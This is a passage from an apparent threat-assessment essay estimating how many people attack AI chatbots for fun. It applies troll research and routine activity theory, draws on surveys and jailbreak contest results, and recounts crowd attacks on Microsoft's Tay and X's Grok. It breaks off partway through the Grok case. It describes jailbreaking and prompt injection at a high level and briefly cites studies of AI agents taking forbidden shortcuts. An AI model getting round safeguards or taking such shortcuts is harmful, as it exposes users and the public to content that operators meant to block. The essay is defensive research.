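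Researchers have studied status less. Nitschinsk and colleagues didn't measure it, and they left the attraction of a large audience to future research. The closest evidence is about narcissism, since narcissists want admiration. In the second of their 2014 studies, Buckels and colleagues found that narcissists didn't enjoy trolling any more than other people did. Volkmer and colleagues likewise found that narcissism didn't help predict the urge to troll once they had accounted for the other traits.

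Findings about trolls may be a poor guide to people who attack AI models. Upsetting a stranger is unlikely to win admiration, but other enthusiasts will respect someone who breaks a well-known company's safeguards. Nearly all the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were happy to be named, whereas trolls usually prefer to hide. A pseudonym on a forum can provide both protection and credit, so wanting to hide doesn't necessarily conflict with wanting recognition.

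### When the target is a machine

A model shows no real distress, so the findings about sadism may not carry over to people who attack one. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* (Voisey and Heintz, 2024) lists revenge, enjoyment and thrill-seeking as goals of trolls in online games, but revenge makes less sense against software. A chatbot might still be a better target than a person in one way, because it seldom retaliates. In the paper's own survey of 160 people, nearly all students, trolls enjoyed trolling others but didn't enjoy being trolled.

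Cruelty can't be ruled out as a motive, though. In 2014, Buckels and colleagues separately measured "vicarious" sadism, using statements about enjoying violence in games and other entertainment. It correlated with their trolling scale at .55, so people who enjoy violence against imaginary victims also tend to troll real ones. Some users may not see a chatbot as an imaginary victim. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one American adult in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the role-play service Character.AI, lists dominating the chatbots for a sense of power and control among their motives.

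People do mistreat chatbots. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), researchers used an automatic tool from OpenAI to score conversations with AI companions for harmful content. Users were overwhelmingly the ones who introduced such content, and the chatbots tended to play along. The scores measure what people wrote, not why, so someone acting out a violent story could get the same score as someone trying to break the rules.

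Yun and colleagues studied motive more directly by building a companion chatbot called Day and having 22 adults talk to it for a month, about 75 hours of conversation in all. Some participants trolled it for fun, when they were drunk or bored, or to test its limits. The researchers' examples of blatant trolling include telling the chatbot "i ate a pencil", which it might challenge or play along with. This is the best direct evidence that people can troll machines for the same reasons they troll other people, but the group was small and the behaviour was very different from a jailbreak.

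However, trolls don't always treat machines as they treat people. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked to people about the toxic comments they had posted online. Many knew they were being toxic and said that they didn't care, or that it was part of online culture. Yet they generally treated the chatbots as legitimate conversation partners, and the researchers think they may have been more open with a chatbot than with a human. The lack of an audience to impress or a filter to beat may have helped.

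If that's right, a list of known trolls would be a poor guide to who attacks AI models. Challenge, novelty and an audience can appeal to people who would never set out to hurt a stranger, so the fringe would be larger for attacks on models than for trolling. Moral scruples could limit its size. *Improving the acceptability of social robots* cites research in which people judged abusing a robot to be as immoral as abusing a human. But insulting a robot looks like bullying, and many people who disapprove of that would see nothing wrong with tricking a chatbot into swearing.

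## Opportunity: routine activity theory applied to a public AI model

Boredom or a bad example can tempt people to misbehave, but they also need an opportunity. In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. A guardian is anyone or anything whose presence makes the crime less likely, such as a neighbour who would notice a stranger climbing through a window. Their account is called routine activity theory because people's daily routines determine how often offenders find unguarded targets.

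Between 1960 and 1975, the reported robbery rate in the United States rose by 263% and the burglary rate by 200%, although poverty and unemployment had fallen in American cities for much of the 1960s. Cohen and Felson argued that crime rose because daily life had moved away from the home. During the 1960s, the proportion of married women in paid work rose by 31%, and female college students as a share of the population rose by 118%. The proportion of homes with nobody in at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Goods also became easier to steal. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

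To test the idea, they built a yearly index of how many households were likely to be empty or to own a lot worth stealing. They added the number of married women in paid work to the number of households without a married couple, and divided by all households. From 1947 to 1974, rates of murder, rape, assault, robbery and burglary all tended to rise with this index, even after they allowed for unemployment and the number of young people. With only 28 yearly figures, and much else in American life changing too, they couldn't rule out some other cause. If their argument is right, though, crime can rise without anyone becoming more inclined to commit it.

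The same could happen with a chatbot. The invented one with 100 million users had a fringe of 12 million people, 0.25% of whom attacked it in an ordinary week. Suppose that 10% of the fringe have an idle hour with the chatbot in a given week, and that 2.5% of those use it to attack:

**12 million × 10% × 2.5% = 30,000 attackers**

If a holiday doubles the number of people with an idle hour, the fringe supplies 60,000 attackers. With the 20,000 from the core, the total rises from 50,000 to 80,000, even though no one has become more eager to break rules.

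Researchers have seldom applied routine activity theory to chatbots. Amidu, in *The Role of AI Chatbots in Facilitating Online Harm*, reviewed 71 studies and found only nine that explicitly applied a theory. Routine activity theory wasn't among the ten theories they used. Some criminologists have recently applied it to AI, but they treat the model as the offender, whereas here it is the target. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for example, tests whether AI models take forbidden shortcuts.

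### What makes a target suitable

Cohen and Felson gave four tests of a suitable target: its value to the offender, its inertia (whatever makes it hard to carry off, such as weight), its visibility and the offender's access to it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), another paper about AI agents as offenders, concludes that a leaked login credential passes all four. The results for AI models are less straightforward and depend on how a developer deploys them. In the table below, an agent with tools is a model that can act through other software, for instance by sending email or making bookings.

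| Test | Chatbot in a private window | Bot that posts in public | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to someone playing | A forbidden answer, or a screenshot of one | A forbidden post under a company's name | A real effect, such as an absurd booking |
| Inertia | The model's trained refusals | Trained refusals | Trained refusals, limited permissions and requests for confirmation |
| Visibility | A famous product, but nobody else sees the chat | Strangers see both the attempt and the reply | Often low, since many agents work inside one company |
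| Access | Anyone with an account, at any hour | Anyone with an account on the platform | The owner, and sometimes anyone whose messages it reads |

The public bot is the most suitable target of the three for someone who wants an audience, because the audience is already there and doesn't have to wonder whether a screenshot is genuine. A thief would probably prefer the agent, especially if it can spend money.

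Value therefore has to be scored separately for each kind of attacker. *Website Defacement and Routine Activities* (Howell, Burruss and colleagues, 2019) compares a burglar, who wants something portable that will sell, with an arsonist, who doesn't care about either. The paper studies website defacement, in which hackers replace a site's content with their own, often as a prank. Defacement is probably the well-studied activity most similar to attacking a chatbot for fun. *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks* (Van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt, 2020) analysed 138,361 defacements of websites hosted in the Netherlands. Attackers with different stated motives, none of them financial, tended to choose different targets, and the study found partial support for the theory's other elements.

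Inertia is the test that fits worst, because when a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, the developer still has everything the user takes away. The nearest equivalent to weight is the model's trained tendency to refuse. Stealing one television doesn't make others like it lighter, but a universal jailbreak removes most of the inertia for everyone who copies it.

### Who guards a chatbot

Later work on the theory divides crime prevention among three roles. As *Deviant Machines* explains, a handler restrains the offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting. A classifier that blocks a message is a guardian. A developer that bans an account acts as a place manager, like a landlord barring a customer from a pub. A handler might be a parent or an employer, but an adult using a chatbot alone generally has none.

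Human moderators can make finer judgements than a classifier, but they can't read millions of conversations as they happen. They mostly act after the forbidden answer has reached the user. Removing a public post before many people have seen it may still protect others, but it doesn't stop the player from winning.

Other users are the least reliable guardians. Passers-by on a street deter burglars just by being there, but a private chat has no onlookers, and the people who gather around a public bot may be encouraging the attacker. Some will report the attacker's post and others will copy it, so an assessor can't assume that a larger crowd means better protection.

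A guardian also has to be capable. In the case examined in *Deviant Machines*, security systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, picked up a warning signal but didn't escalate it. A classifier that flags conversations for a queue nobody reads has the same defect. The certainty of being caught may matter more than the severity of the punishment, as it did in deterrence research cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. If so, a small penalty that nearly always follows would deter more than a lifetime ban that rarely does, although neither may deter a player who can open a new account in two minutes. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights and runs it at home has no outside guardian.

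### No shared place or time

Routine activity theory requires the offender and the target to be in the same place, as a burglar and a house must be. Majid Yar argued in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005), reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), that this requirement doesn't transfer easily to the internet, where distance hardly matters and one person can reach thousands at once. He accepted that much of the theory could be adapted, but thought the differences were too great to apply it wholesale. Howell and colleagues agree with Reyns and others, who replied in 2011 that a network brings offender and victim together wherever they are.

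The reply works well for a chatbot because each conversation happens on one service and has a beginning and an end, which is enough of a place and a time. Online activity also follows daily rhythms. Howell and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which attacks on a university's network were more likely during business hours, when more of its computers were in use.

But Yar's objection still partly holds, because a chatbot is always available. American homes were left empty more often than before, which could explain a rise in burglary. Anyone can open a public chatbot at any hour, so its availability can't explain why attacks go up one week and down the next. That variation has to come from the users and from changes to the product.

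Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested the theory on 9,161 people and six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly affected who became a victim. Access and people's own precautions had mixed effects, while the value of the target and technical protection had almost no effect. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* also describes conflicting results. This evidence concerns ordinary people as victims, and antivirus software on a home computer differs greatly from a classifier on a company's servers. Still, a prediction about a chatbot has better support if it is based on visibility than if it is based on guardianship, the theory's term for precautions and technical protection.

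### Motives, and guardians that attract

Cohen and Felson assumed that plenty of people were willing to steal and asked what allowed them to. Van de Weijer and colleagues complain that later researchers have likewise mostly treated motivation as a constant. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to count attackers, because they can't use the theory to tell whether a chatbot's latent pool contains 100,000 people or 20 million. The theory can only help to explain what proportion of them become active, and when.

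The theory also assumes that offenders prefer to avoid guardians. A player may want to face one, since getting past the guardian can be the whole point, and beating a stronger one may be more satisfying.

The best available evidence on defacement suggests the opposite. Howell and colleagues studied nearly 13,000 defacements from 2017, mostly of government sites, that hackers had reported to the archive Zone-H. The hackers chose a motive from a list that included "just for fun". Across 114 countries, each extra percentage point of national income spent on the military was associated with about 47% fewer defacements for fun, after adjustment for the number of internet users. Hackers acting for fun therefore seemed to avoid countries with a stronger guardian. Political defacements showed no such pattern.

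Military spending is a very indirect measure of who guards a website, as Howell and colleagues more or less admit. National computer emergency teams, which seem far more relevant, had no significant effect. The data on motives are also doubtful. Hoffman (2024), in *An Evidence-Based Investigation on The Offending Behaviors of Website Defacers*, warns that over half of the studies in this field use a data source that measures motives badly, apparently Zone-H's list.

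Defacers might also avoid guardians, when people who attack chatbots don't, because defacers have more targets to choose from. Howell and colleagues suggest that recreational hackers prize the number of sites they have defaced, and a defacer who wants a high count can skip a difficult site and try another. Only a few chatbots are famous, so an attacker who wants to beat a famous one has to face its safeguards. A stronger safeguard would probably put off most casual attackers and attract a few skilled ones. The number of attackers could then fall while the chance that one of them finds a universal jailbreak falls by less, or even rises.

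A guardian can also become an audience. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers told AI agents that a human auditor was reviewing their group chat. The agents' posts about their own tasks doubled, perhaps because they saw the auditor as someone to report problems to. This is weak evidence about human players, since the subjects were AI agents and many were flagging a faulty test. But a person might write an outrageous message precisely because a moderator will have to read it.

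### Is the theory circular?

Calling a chatbot a suitable target with no capable guardian doesn't explain a wave of attacks if the only evidence for either claim is that the attacks happened. Steinmetz (2025) raises this problem in *Routine Activities Theory?*, a critique in the journal *Victims & Offenders*. He also argues that if suitability means whatever the offender thinks is suitable, the theory becomes indistinguishable from older ones in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its drawbacks. He finds the theory vague about which routines matter and how they produce crime, and recommends using it as an "approach", a way of organising the facts, rather than as a theory of causes.

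Felson (2025), in *Twelve Tests for Tautology, Applied to the Routine Activity Approach*, answered the charge of circularity in the same journal. He applied a dozen tests to the 1979 paper, including whether experiments could bear on its claims and whether it allowed for exceptions, and concluded that it passed them all. He was judging his own work, but he's right that the original argument could have failed, because crime might not have risen as people spent more time away from home. His tests don't address Steinmetz's complaint about vagueness. An assessor can avoid the circularity by scoring the target and its guardians before the attacks arrive, then checking whether the scores predicted them.

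### Predictions that an assessor could check

Attacks should rise after a launch, a new feature, the opening of a public reply channel or an increase in people's free time, even if nobody's motives change. To check any of these predictions, a developer needs a count that isn't affected by changes in its detection efforts. New models often come with new classifiers, which may catch attempts that the old ones missed. The developer could instead run one fixed classifier over random samples of conversations from before and after the change. It could also count accounts instead of messages, so that one persistent person isn't counted many times.

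A launch brings in more users, so the number of attackers should grow even if the proportion of users who attack stays at, say, 0.05%. If the proportion also jumps, opportunity alone may not explain the increase, because being first to break a new model carries prestige. A staggered release would help separate the effects of opportunity and prestige. If a model opens in one country a month before it opens in another, the developer can compare how often existing users in the two countries attack during that month, provided it can account for people who get in early from abroad.

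New features are easier to test because a developer can give one to a random half of its users. The two halves should have the same motives on average, so any difference in the number of attackers comes from the feature. The developer should count attacks on the whole product, because people who used to attack the text chat may have moved to a new image generator, leaving the total unchanged.

For a public reply channel, the best comparison is between the same model in a private app and as a bot that answers in public, ideally with the same people using both. Outsiders could do part of this without the company's help, since they can collect the public posts and see how many views each one got. If visibility matters, attempts should increase when the channel opens and be most common in threads that already have a large audience. (A later section describes two such bots, Tay and Grok.)

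Some evidence already links free time to hacking. The Conversation's *The coronavirus pandemic moved life online* (2020), by the criminologists David Maimon and C. Jordan Howell, reports that hackers defaced 50% more websites per day in April 2020 than in April 2019. The rise began in late March, as lockdowns spread. First-time defacers rose from 3.41 a day in February to 6.31 in April, an increase of 85%, while sophisticated attacks on government and large business sites rose by only 22%. This is what one would expect if spare time mainly leads beginners to start hacking. But lockdown also made people bored and lonely and pushed more businesses online, so it changed motives and targets along with free time.

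Hoffman followed the hacking careers of 230 defacers to see whether they attacked more on holidays, when they might have more time and security staff might be away. The effects varied, which he took as a reason to question how well the idea of a guardian works online. Perhaps people spend some holidays with family and have no more free time than usual. School holidays would be a better test for chatbots, because regions often take them in different weeks. For the same model in the same week, a developer could compare attack rates per active user between regions where schools are closed and regions where they're open. If the two rates are the same, an assessor should stop adding extra attackers for the summer.

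## How many recreational adversaries there are

Nobody has counted recreational adversaries directly, so an assessor has to start from a population of known size and narrow it step by step. One workable sequence runs from all adults to regular chatbot users, then to people who have ever pushed past a refusal, people who did so for fun, people who do it repeatedly, people skilled enough to beat strong safeguards, and finally people who publish what they find. Each step multiplies the previous group by a fraction:

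**people who attack for fun = adults × share who use chatbots weekly × share of weekly users who attack for fun**

Each fraction has to describe the group it multiplies. If 13% of weekly users attack for fun, applying that 13% to all adults would count millions of people who have never opened a chatbot. A survey of British adults supplies the first few fractions. The later ones have to come from contests and are much less reliable.

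### The UK survey

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample closely matched the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. 1,166 people (35.7%) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert dropped 137 who had failed a quality check, rushed, or said they didn't use chatbots after all, which left 906.

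Of the 834 people whose answers appear in the results, 483 said a chatbot had never intentionally refused them something, 186 said it had happened once and 165 said more than once. Among those who had been refused, 114 said they had tried once to get the chatbot to produce what it had refused, and 117 said they had tried "frequently". Together these two groups make up 28% of the 834, or about a quarter of the 906. Men were twice as likely as women to have tried (32% against 16%).

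When Grosse and Ebert asked why, 121 people named fun or entertainment, 129 named exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits, and 120 wanted the information. People could give more than one reason; 65 gave two and 38 gave all three.

The paper also gives a figure of 191 people with a single motive, which doesn't fit these totals. The three motives received 370 mentions. The 65 people with two motives and the 38 with three account for 244 of those, which leaves 126 people with one. These groups add up to 229 people, and two more wrote in reasons of their own, for a total of 231, the number who had tried. The 191 probably combines the 126 people with one motive and the 65 with two.

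Between 18 and 83 people attacked a chatbot only for fun. Of the 121 who named fun as a motive, 38 named every motive, and up to 65 of the other 83 could have had a second one.

### From percentages to people

The 121 people are 13.4% of the 906 regular users, so the share of all adults is:

**35.7% × 13.4% ≈ 4.8%**

The Office for National Statistics put the UK population at 69.3 million in mid-2024, of whom about 55 million were adults. On these figures, roughly 2.6 million British adults had at some time tried to get past a chatbot's refusal at least partly for fun. Allowing only for sampling error, the range is about 2.2 to 3.1 million. The 13.4% is more than twice the 5.6% of people who told Buckels and colleagues that trolling was their favourite activity in comment sections, though having done something once is a much weaker criterion than liking it best.

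The biggest weakness is that the 2.6 million includes everyone who had ever attacked, however long ago. ChatGPT had been public for about 82 weeks when the survey ran. If each person had attacked in just one of those weeks, the average week would have had about 32,000 attackers. About half of everyone who had pushed past a refusal said they did it frequently. If half of the 2.6 million had therefore attacked in ten different weeks each, and the other half in one, the weekly average would have been about 175,000. The survey is consistent with either number, and both are far below 2.6 million.

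The question also covers any push past a refusal, however mild. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Neither gave fun as the reason, but someone who reworded a question twice and found it funny would have counted among the 121. In early trials of the questionnaire, volunteers found the questions on this subject unclear. Grosse and Ebert rewrote the questions, and a second set of testers had only minor comments.

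Other features of the survey lower the estimate. It left out people who use chatbots less than once a week and everyone under 18, although bored teenagers are an obvious source of recreational attacks. It may also have missed people who copied a jailbreak that worked the first time, because they never had a refusal to overcome.

Use has also grown since 2024. If 60% of adults now used a chatbot every week and the 13.4% rate still held, the total would be about 4.4 million. That rate might not hold, because people who start later may be less curious about the technology, and today's models refuse different things. Grosse and Ebert found that very recent and very long-standing users had both tried more often than those in between.

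### Logs and forums

Conversation logs record what people did, so they don't rely on people's memories. For *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, judges read the complete logs of 2,000 people who talked to Microsoft's chatbot Zo in 2016 and 2017. At least three judges reviewed each person and had to agree on a main motive. After setting aside the 26% who barely tried the bot, they classed 16.1% of the rest as trolls, or about 12% of the whole sample. The typical troll wanted to trick Zo into saying something inappropriate and post the result to embarrass Microsoft, which closely matches the definition of a recreational adversary.

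But the 12% isn't an estimate for Zo's million or so users. The researchers chose the sample to cover a range of platforms, periods and levels of activity, so it probably has too many heavy users. Zo also existed to entertain people, so a tool that most people use to draft emails should attract a smaller share of trolls.

Newer log studies have mostly counted attacks, not attackers. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a search of real chatbot conversations for jailbreak attempts by users whom nobody had asked to attack. The search found 5,700 distinct clusters of tactics. The number of people could be far higher or lower than that, because one inventive person could account for dozens of clusters, while a thousand people copying one post might add only one. Grosse and Ebert suggest checking self-reports like theirs against WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.

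To count attackers from logs, an analyst needs a rule for deciding which accounts are attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which reports tests of a newer set of Anthropic's safeguards, counts queries in its attack programme only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This was meant to exclude people who were there for something else. A developer could apply a similar threshold to ordinary traffic, but it would also catch a nurse who often asks about dangerous doses.

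Forum membership is an even looser measure. It includes people who only read, people who joined once and forgot about it, and sometimes defenders, such as the members of Microsoft's Zo team who joined troll communities to see what attacks were coming. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack contest whose organisers held office hours on a chat server with more than 20,000 members. About 2,800 people entered. Even if all of them had come from that server, about six in seven of its members would have stayed out, despite the prizes and the organisers' promotion.

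### Who turns up to public challenges

Contests give the best evidence on skill, because the organisers know how many people tried and what they achieved. In HackAPrompt, which Schulhoff and colleagues ran in 2023, competitors tried to make models ignore their instructions and print a set phrase. They solved nine of the ten tasks within a few days, but nobody ever solved the tenth.

In a private programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a model behind its new classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper, reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each, and nobody succeeded. The estimate of hours is rough, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, because it rests on fewer than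 60 survey responses.

Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the challenge, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Only one of them, a team of two, had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, though another came close. The success rate was therefore 1.2% for clearing the challenge and 0.3% for a universal jailbreak. Both rates may be slightly high, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 as the number who passed the first question, which may leave out people who failed it.

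The company Gray Swan runs larger contests, in which people try to make AI agents break their rules or carry out harmful actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one from March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers another from late 2025. Attackers succeeded against every model in both contests.

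| Challenge | People | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 prompts | Nine of ten tasks solved |
| Anthropic, private programme | About 183 active | About 4,720 hours | None |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | Four entrants cleared all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 attempts |
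| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 attempts |

Gray Swan and HackAPrompt counted attempts but not hours. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants completed about 81 chats an hour. At that pace, the first Gray Swan contest would have taken about 22,000 hours and the second about 3,400, though participants who automated part of the work would have needed fewer.

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each Gray Swan contest, though the share of people who succeeded could differ. In the second contest, the 50 most active participants were responsible for roughly 88% of the activity, or about 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and tasks with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The number of people who can find a reusable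 jailbreak may therefore be tiny even when the number who try is large.

Contest turnout is a poor measure of how many people attack for fun, since contestants have permission and usually a chance of winning money. Gray Swan's first contest offered $171,800, about 4.3 times the $40,000 offered in its second, and drew about 4.3 times as many people. The match is partly luck, since the contests differed in length and task, but it suggests that money attracts people. A Microsoft contest with a $10,000 prize pool drew 621 registered participants and 370,724 submissions (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge*, 2025).

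Anthropic's public challenge is the closest to recreation because it opened without a prize. The company added $10,000 and $20,000 prizes on the third day but published totals only for the whole week, so outsiders can't tell how many people took part before it offered money. Players of the online game in *Tensor Trust* wrote more than 126,000 attacks on one another's AI defences, which is good evidence that people will do this as a game, although attacking was part of the rules.

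Contests also miss nearly everyone who has ever tried to attack a model. If all 2,800 HackAPrompt entrants had been British, they would have been about one in 900 of the 2.6 million. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late 2024 exercise that was open to all US residents and enrolled 457 people. Later contests may have reached more. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's second contest through August 2026, along with a three-week public bounty that it calls the largest of its kind so far.

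### Estimating the people on no list

Criminologists have a similar problem with offenders who never come to the attention of the police. One of their methods, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks 100 fish, puts them back, and later catches another 100. If ten of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably took about a tenth of the lake, so the lake holds about 1,000 fish. Researchers who study hidden groups such as drug users replace the two catches with two lists, for instance from the police and from clinics. If the lists have *a* and *b* people on them, and *m* people are on both, the estimate is:

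**total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m***

Suppose 400 people posted jailbreaks for a chatbot on a forum in March, the developer flagged 500 people for repeated attacks that month, and 50 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 500 ÷ 50 = 4,000. The lists contain only 850 different people, so about 3,150 attackers are on neither. With chance as the only source of error, the total could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 4,900.

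The method assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists, that the analyst can recognise the same person on both, that being on one list doesn't change the odds of being on the other, and that everyone has a similar chance of appearing. All four assumptions are doubtful here. People use different names on a forum and on a chatbot account. If the analyst missed half of the true matches, *m* would fall to 25 and the estimate would double to 8,000. But people who post jailbreaks probably attack more often and so get flagged more often. If that raised the overlap to 100, the estimate would drop to 2,000. A third list helps an analyst detect this dependence, but adding more lists won't reveal people who never post and never trigger a filter.

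Two real lists show how badly the formula can fail. Schulhoff and colleagues credit four HackAPrompt winners as co-authors, and Anthropic named five people behind the four entries that cleared its public challenge. Valen Tagliabue is on both lists, so the formula gives 4 × 5 ÷ 1 = 20 expert attackers in the world, which is surely far too low. People who enter one contest are much more likely than other experts to enter the next, and an overlap of one person is too small to support any estimate. Still, it is a little striking that such short lists, made two years apart, overlap at all. The overlap fits the impression from Gray Swan that the same few people do much of the successful work.

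A developer with only its own logs can use a related formula from the statistician Anne Chao. If *f*₁ people appear in the log exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, at least *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂ people were probably active without appearing. With 600 people flagged once and 100 flagged twice, that is at least 1,800 unseen attackers. The formula relies on the reasoning that if few people are flagged a second time, the filter must be missing many others altogether. The estimate will be far too high if the developer bans people at the first flag, because almost nobody then gets a second one.

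### A range for each group

The ranges below are for UK adults in mid-2024. They are judgements based on the evidence above, not confidence intervals.

| Group | Best guess | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 55 million | 54–56 million | About 1 |
| Weekly chatbot users | 19.6 million | 15–21 million | 1.4 |
| Ever pushed past a refusal | 5 million | 3–6 million | 2 |
| Did so at least partly for fun | 2.6 million | 0.4–4.6 million | About 12 |
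| Did so for fun repeatedly | 1.3 million | 0.2–2.3 million | About 12 |
| Can beat strong safeguards | No good guess | 10–15,000 | 1,500 |
| Can do so and publish | No good guess | 1–7,500 | 7,500 |

The range for weekly users extends further down than up because people who answer surveys online probably use chatbots more than the public does. The range for people who did it for fun is wide mostly because it covers different definitions of that group. The low end includes only people with no other motive, who could number as few as 18 respondents. The high end adds everyone who was exploring the chatbot's limits, which could bring the number to 212 of the 906. The next row assumes that people who attack for fun repeat it as often as everyone else who pushed past a refusal, about half the time. Grosse and Ebert don't break down frequency by motive, so this assumption could easily be wrong.

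The upper figure for skill is the 1.3 million repeaters multiplied by the 1.2% success rate from Anthropic's public challenge. This is almost certainly too high, since people who enter such a challenge should be more skilled than the average repeater. The lower figure is based on only about 200 people in the world having the skill, one in twenty of them British. The range for publishing is based on between a tenth and a half of the skilled group posting what they find. There is very little evidence for that share, because Inie and colleagues found their interviewees among people who already posted.

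More surveys would improve the estimates in the upper rows, especially if they asked whether people had tried an attack in the past month, but they would do little for the last row, skilled publishers. Even at the top of its range, that row includes only about one weekly user in 2,600, so a survey the size of Grosse and Ebert's would probably not include any. Finding 50 would require surveying about 130,000 weekly users. Matching names across forums, contest leaderboards and bounty programmes would be much cheaper, even though pseudonyms make it difficult.

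## Crowds that turn on a public bot

The number of people who attack a bot in an ordinary week is a poor predictor of the number in its worst week. When a bot answers in public, thousands of people can start attacking it within hours, including many who had never thought of doing so. Two well-documented cases are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted about 16 hours on Twitter in 2016, and Grok, the chatbot on X (formerly Twitter), which users flooded with requests to undress people in photographs around New Year 2026.

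Coordinated manipulation means that several people agree to push a system towards an output its operator doesn't want. The simplest form is an organised raid, in which somebody names a target on a message board and the members go there together. A crowd can also form without a plan, when people imitate a result they have seen someone else get. In both cases the operator sees a sudden jump in similar messages. An operator who watches message boards may get some warning of a raid, because the call to join comes before the jump. Imitation spreads from posts that many people have already seen, so its first sign is usually the bot's own output.

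### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenage girl and learned from the people who talked to it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), within a few hours someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and urged others to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The trolls used one of Tay's built-in features to make it publish their words as its own. Tay also absorbed some of what they wrote and began making similar remarks in reply to innocent questions.

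Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in those 16 hours (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says more than 96,000), or about 100 a minute, including harmless ones. IEEE Spectrum calls the abusive share "troubling" but gives no number, and Microsoft had deleted most of the tweets by the following afternoon. The number of people involved is just as uncertain, since a few hundred persistent trolls could have produced thousands of offensive posts.

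Microsoft first blamed a "coordinated effort by some users", according to Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills 'inappropriate' AI chatbot that learned too much online*. Its later statement, quoted in The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), called it "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes people joining in once they noticed that Tay would say almost anything, and mentions 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, as further sources of trolls. Tay therefore faced both a raid and imitation, in unknown proportions. Microsoft had some reason to stress the raid, because an attack sounds less like the company's fault than a prank that any bored person could copy.

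Critics replied that the design was at fault. The computer scientist Kris Hammond told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't believe Microsoft hadn't seen this coming, and Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots at another company, called Tay "an example of bad design". Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted when another user prompted it, wrote that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

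In a blog post that Neowin quotes, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft's research division, said the company had prepared with filters, user studies and stress tests. But he also admitted a "critical oversight" and took "full responsibility" for it, according to PCWorld.

The critics are right that a better bot would have survived, but the number of successful attacks depends on how many attempts the crowd makes as well as on the bot's design. On a public bot, each success also attracts more attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that every forbidden post prompts onlookers to make three more attempts. If 90% of attempts succeed, each success leads to 2.7 more, and the number of successes per round grows from ten to about 1,400 after five more rounds. If 30% succeed, each success leads to only 0.9 more, and the number per round falls from ten to about six over the same period.

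So an imperfect safeguard can stop imitation from spreading. In the example, it only has to refuse more than two in three attempts. It would do less against a raid, because raiders arrive together whether or not anyone has succeeded yet.

Microsoft never restored Tay in its original form, but some months later it released Zo, the chatbot whose logs supplied an estimate of trolls in the previous section. Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion and ran until 2019. Many people tried to trick it, but it didn't collapse as Tay had. The restrictions probably helped, though a second Microsoft bot was also less of a novelty.

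### Grok

Anyone on X can prompt Grok by mentioning its account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. According to The Independent, X gave users a feature on 29 December 2025 that could alter real photographs, including by removing people's clothes. On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

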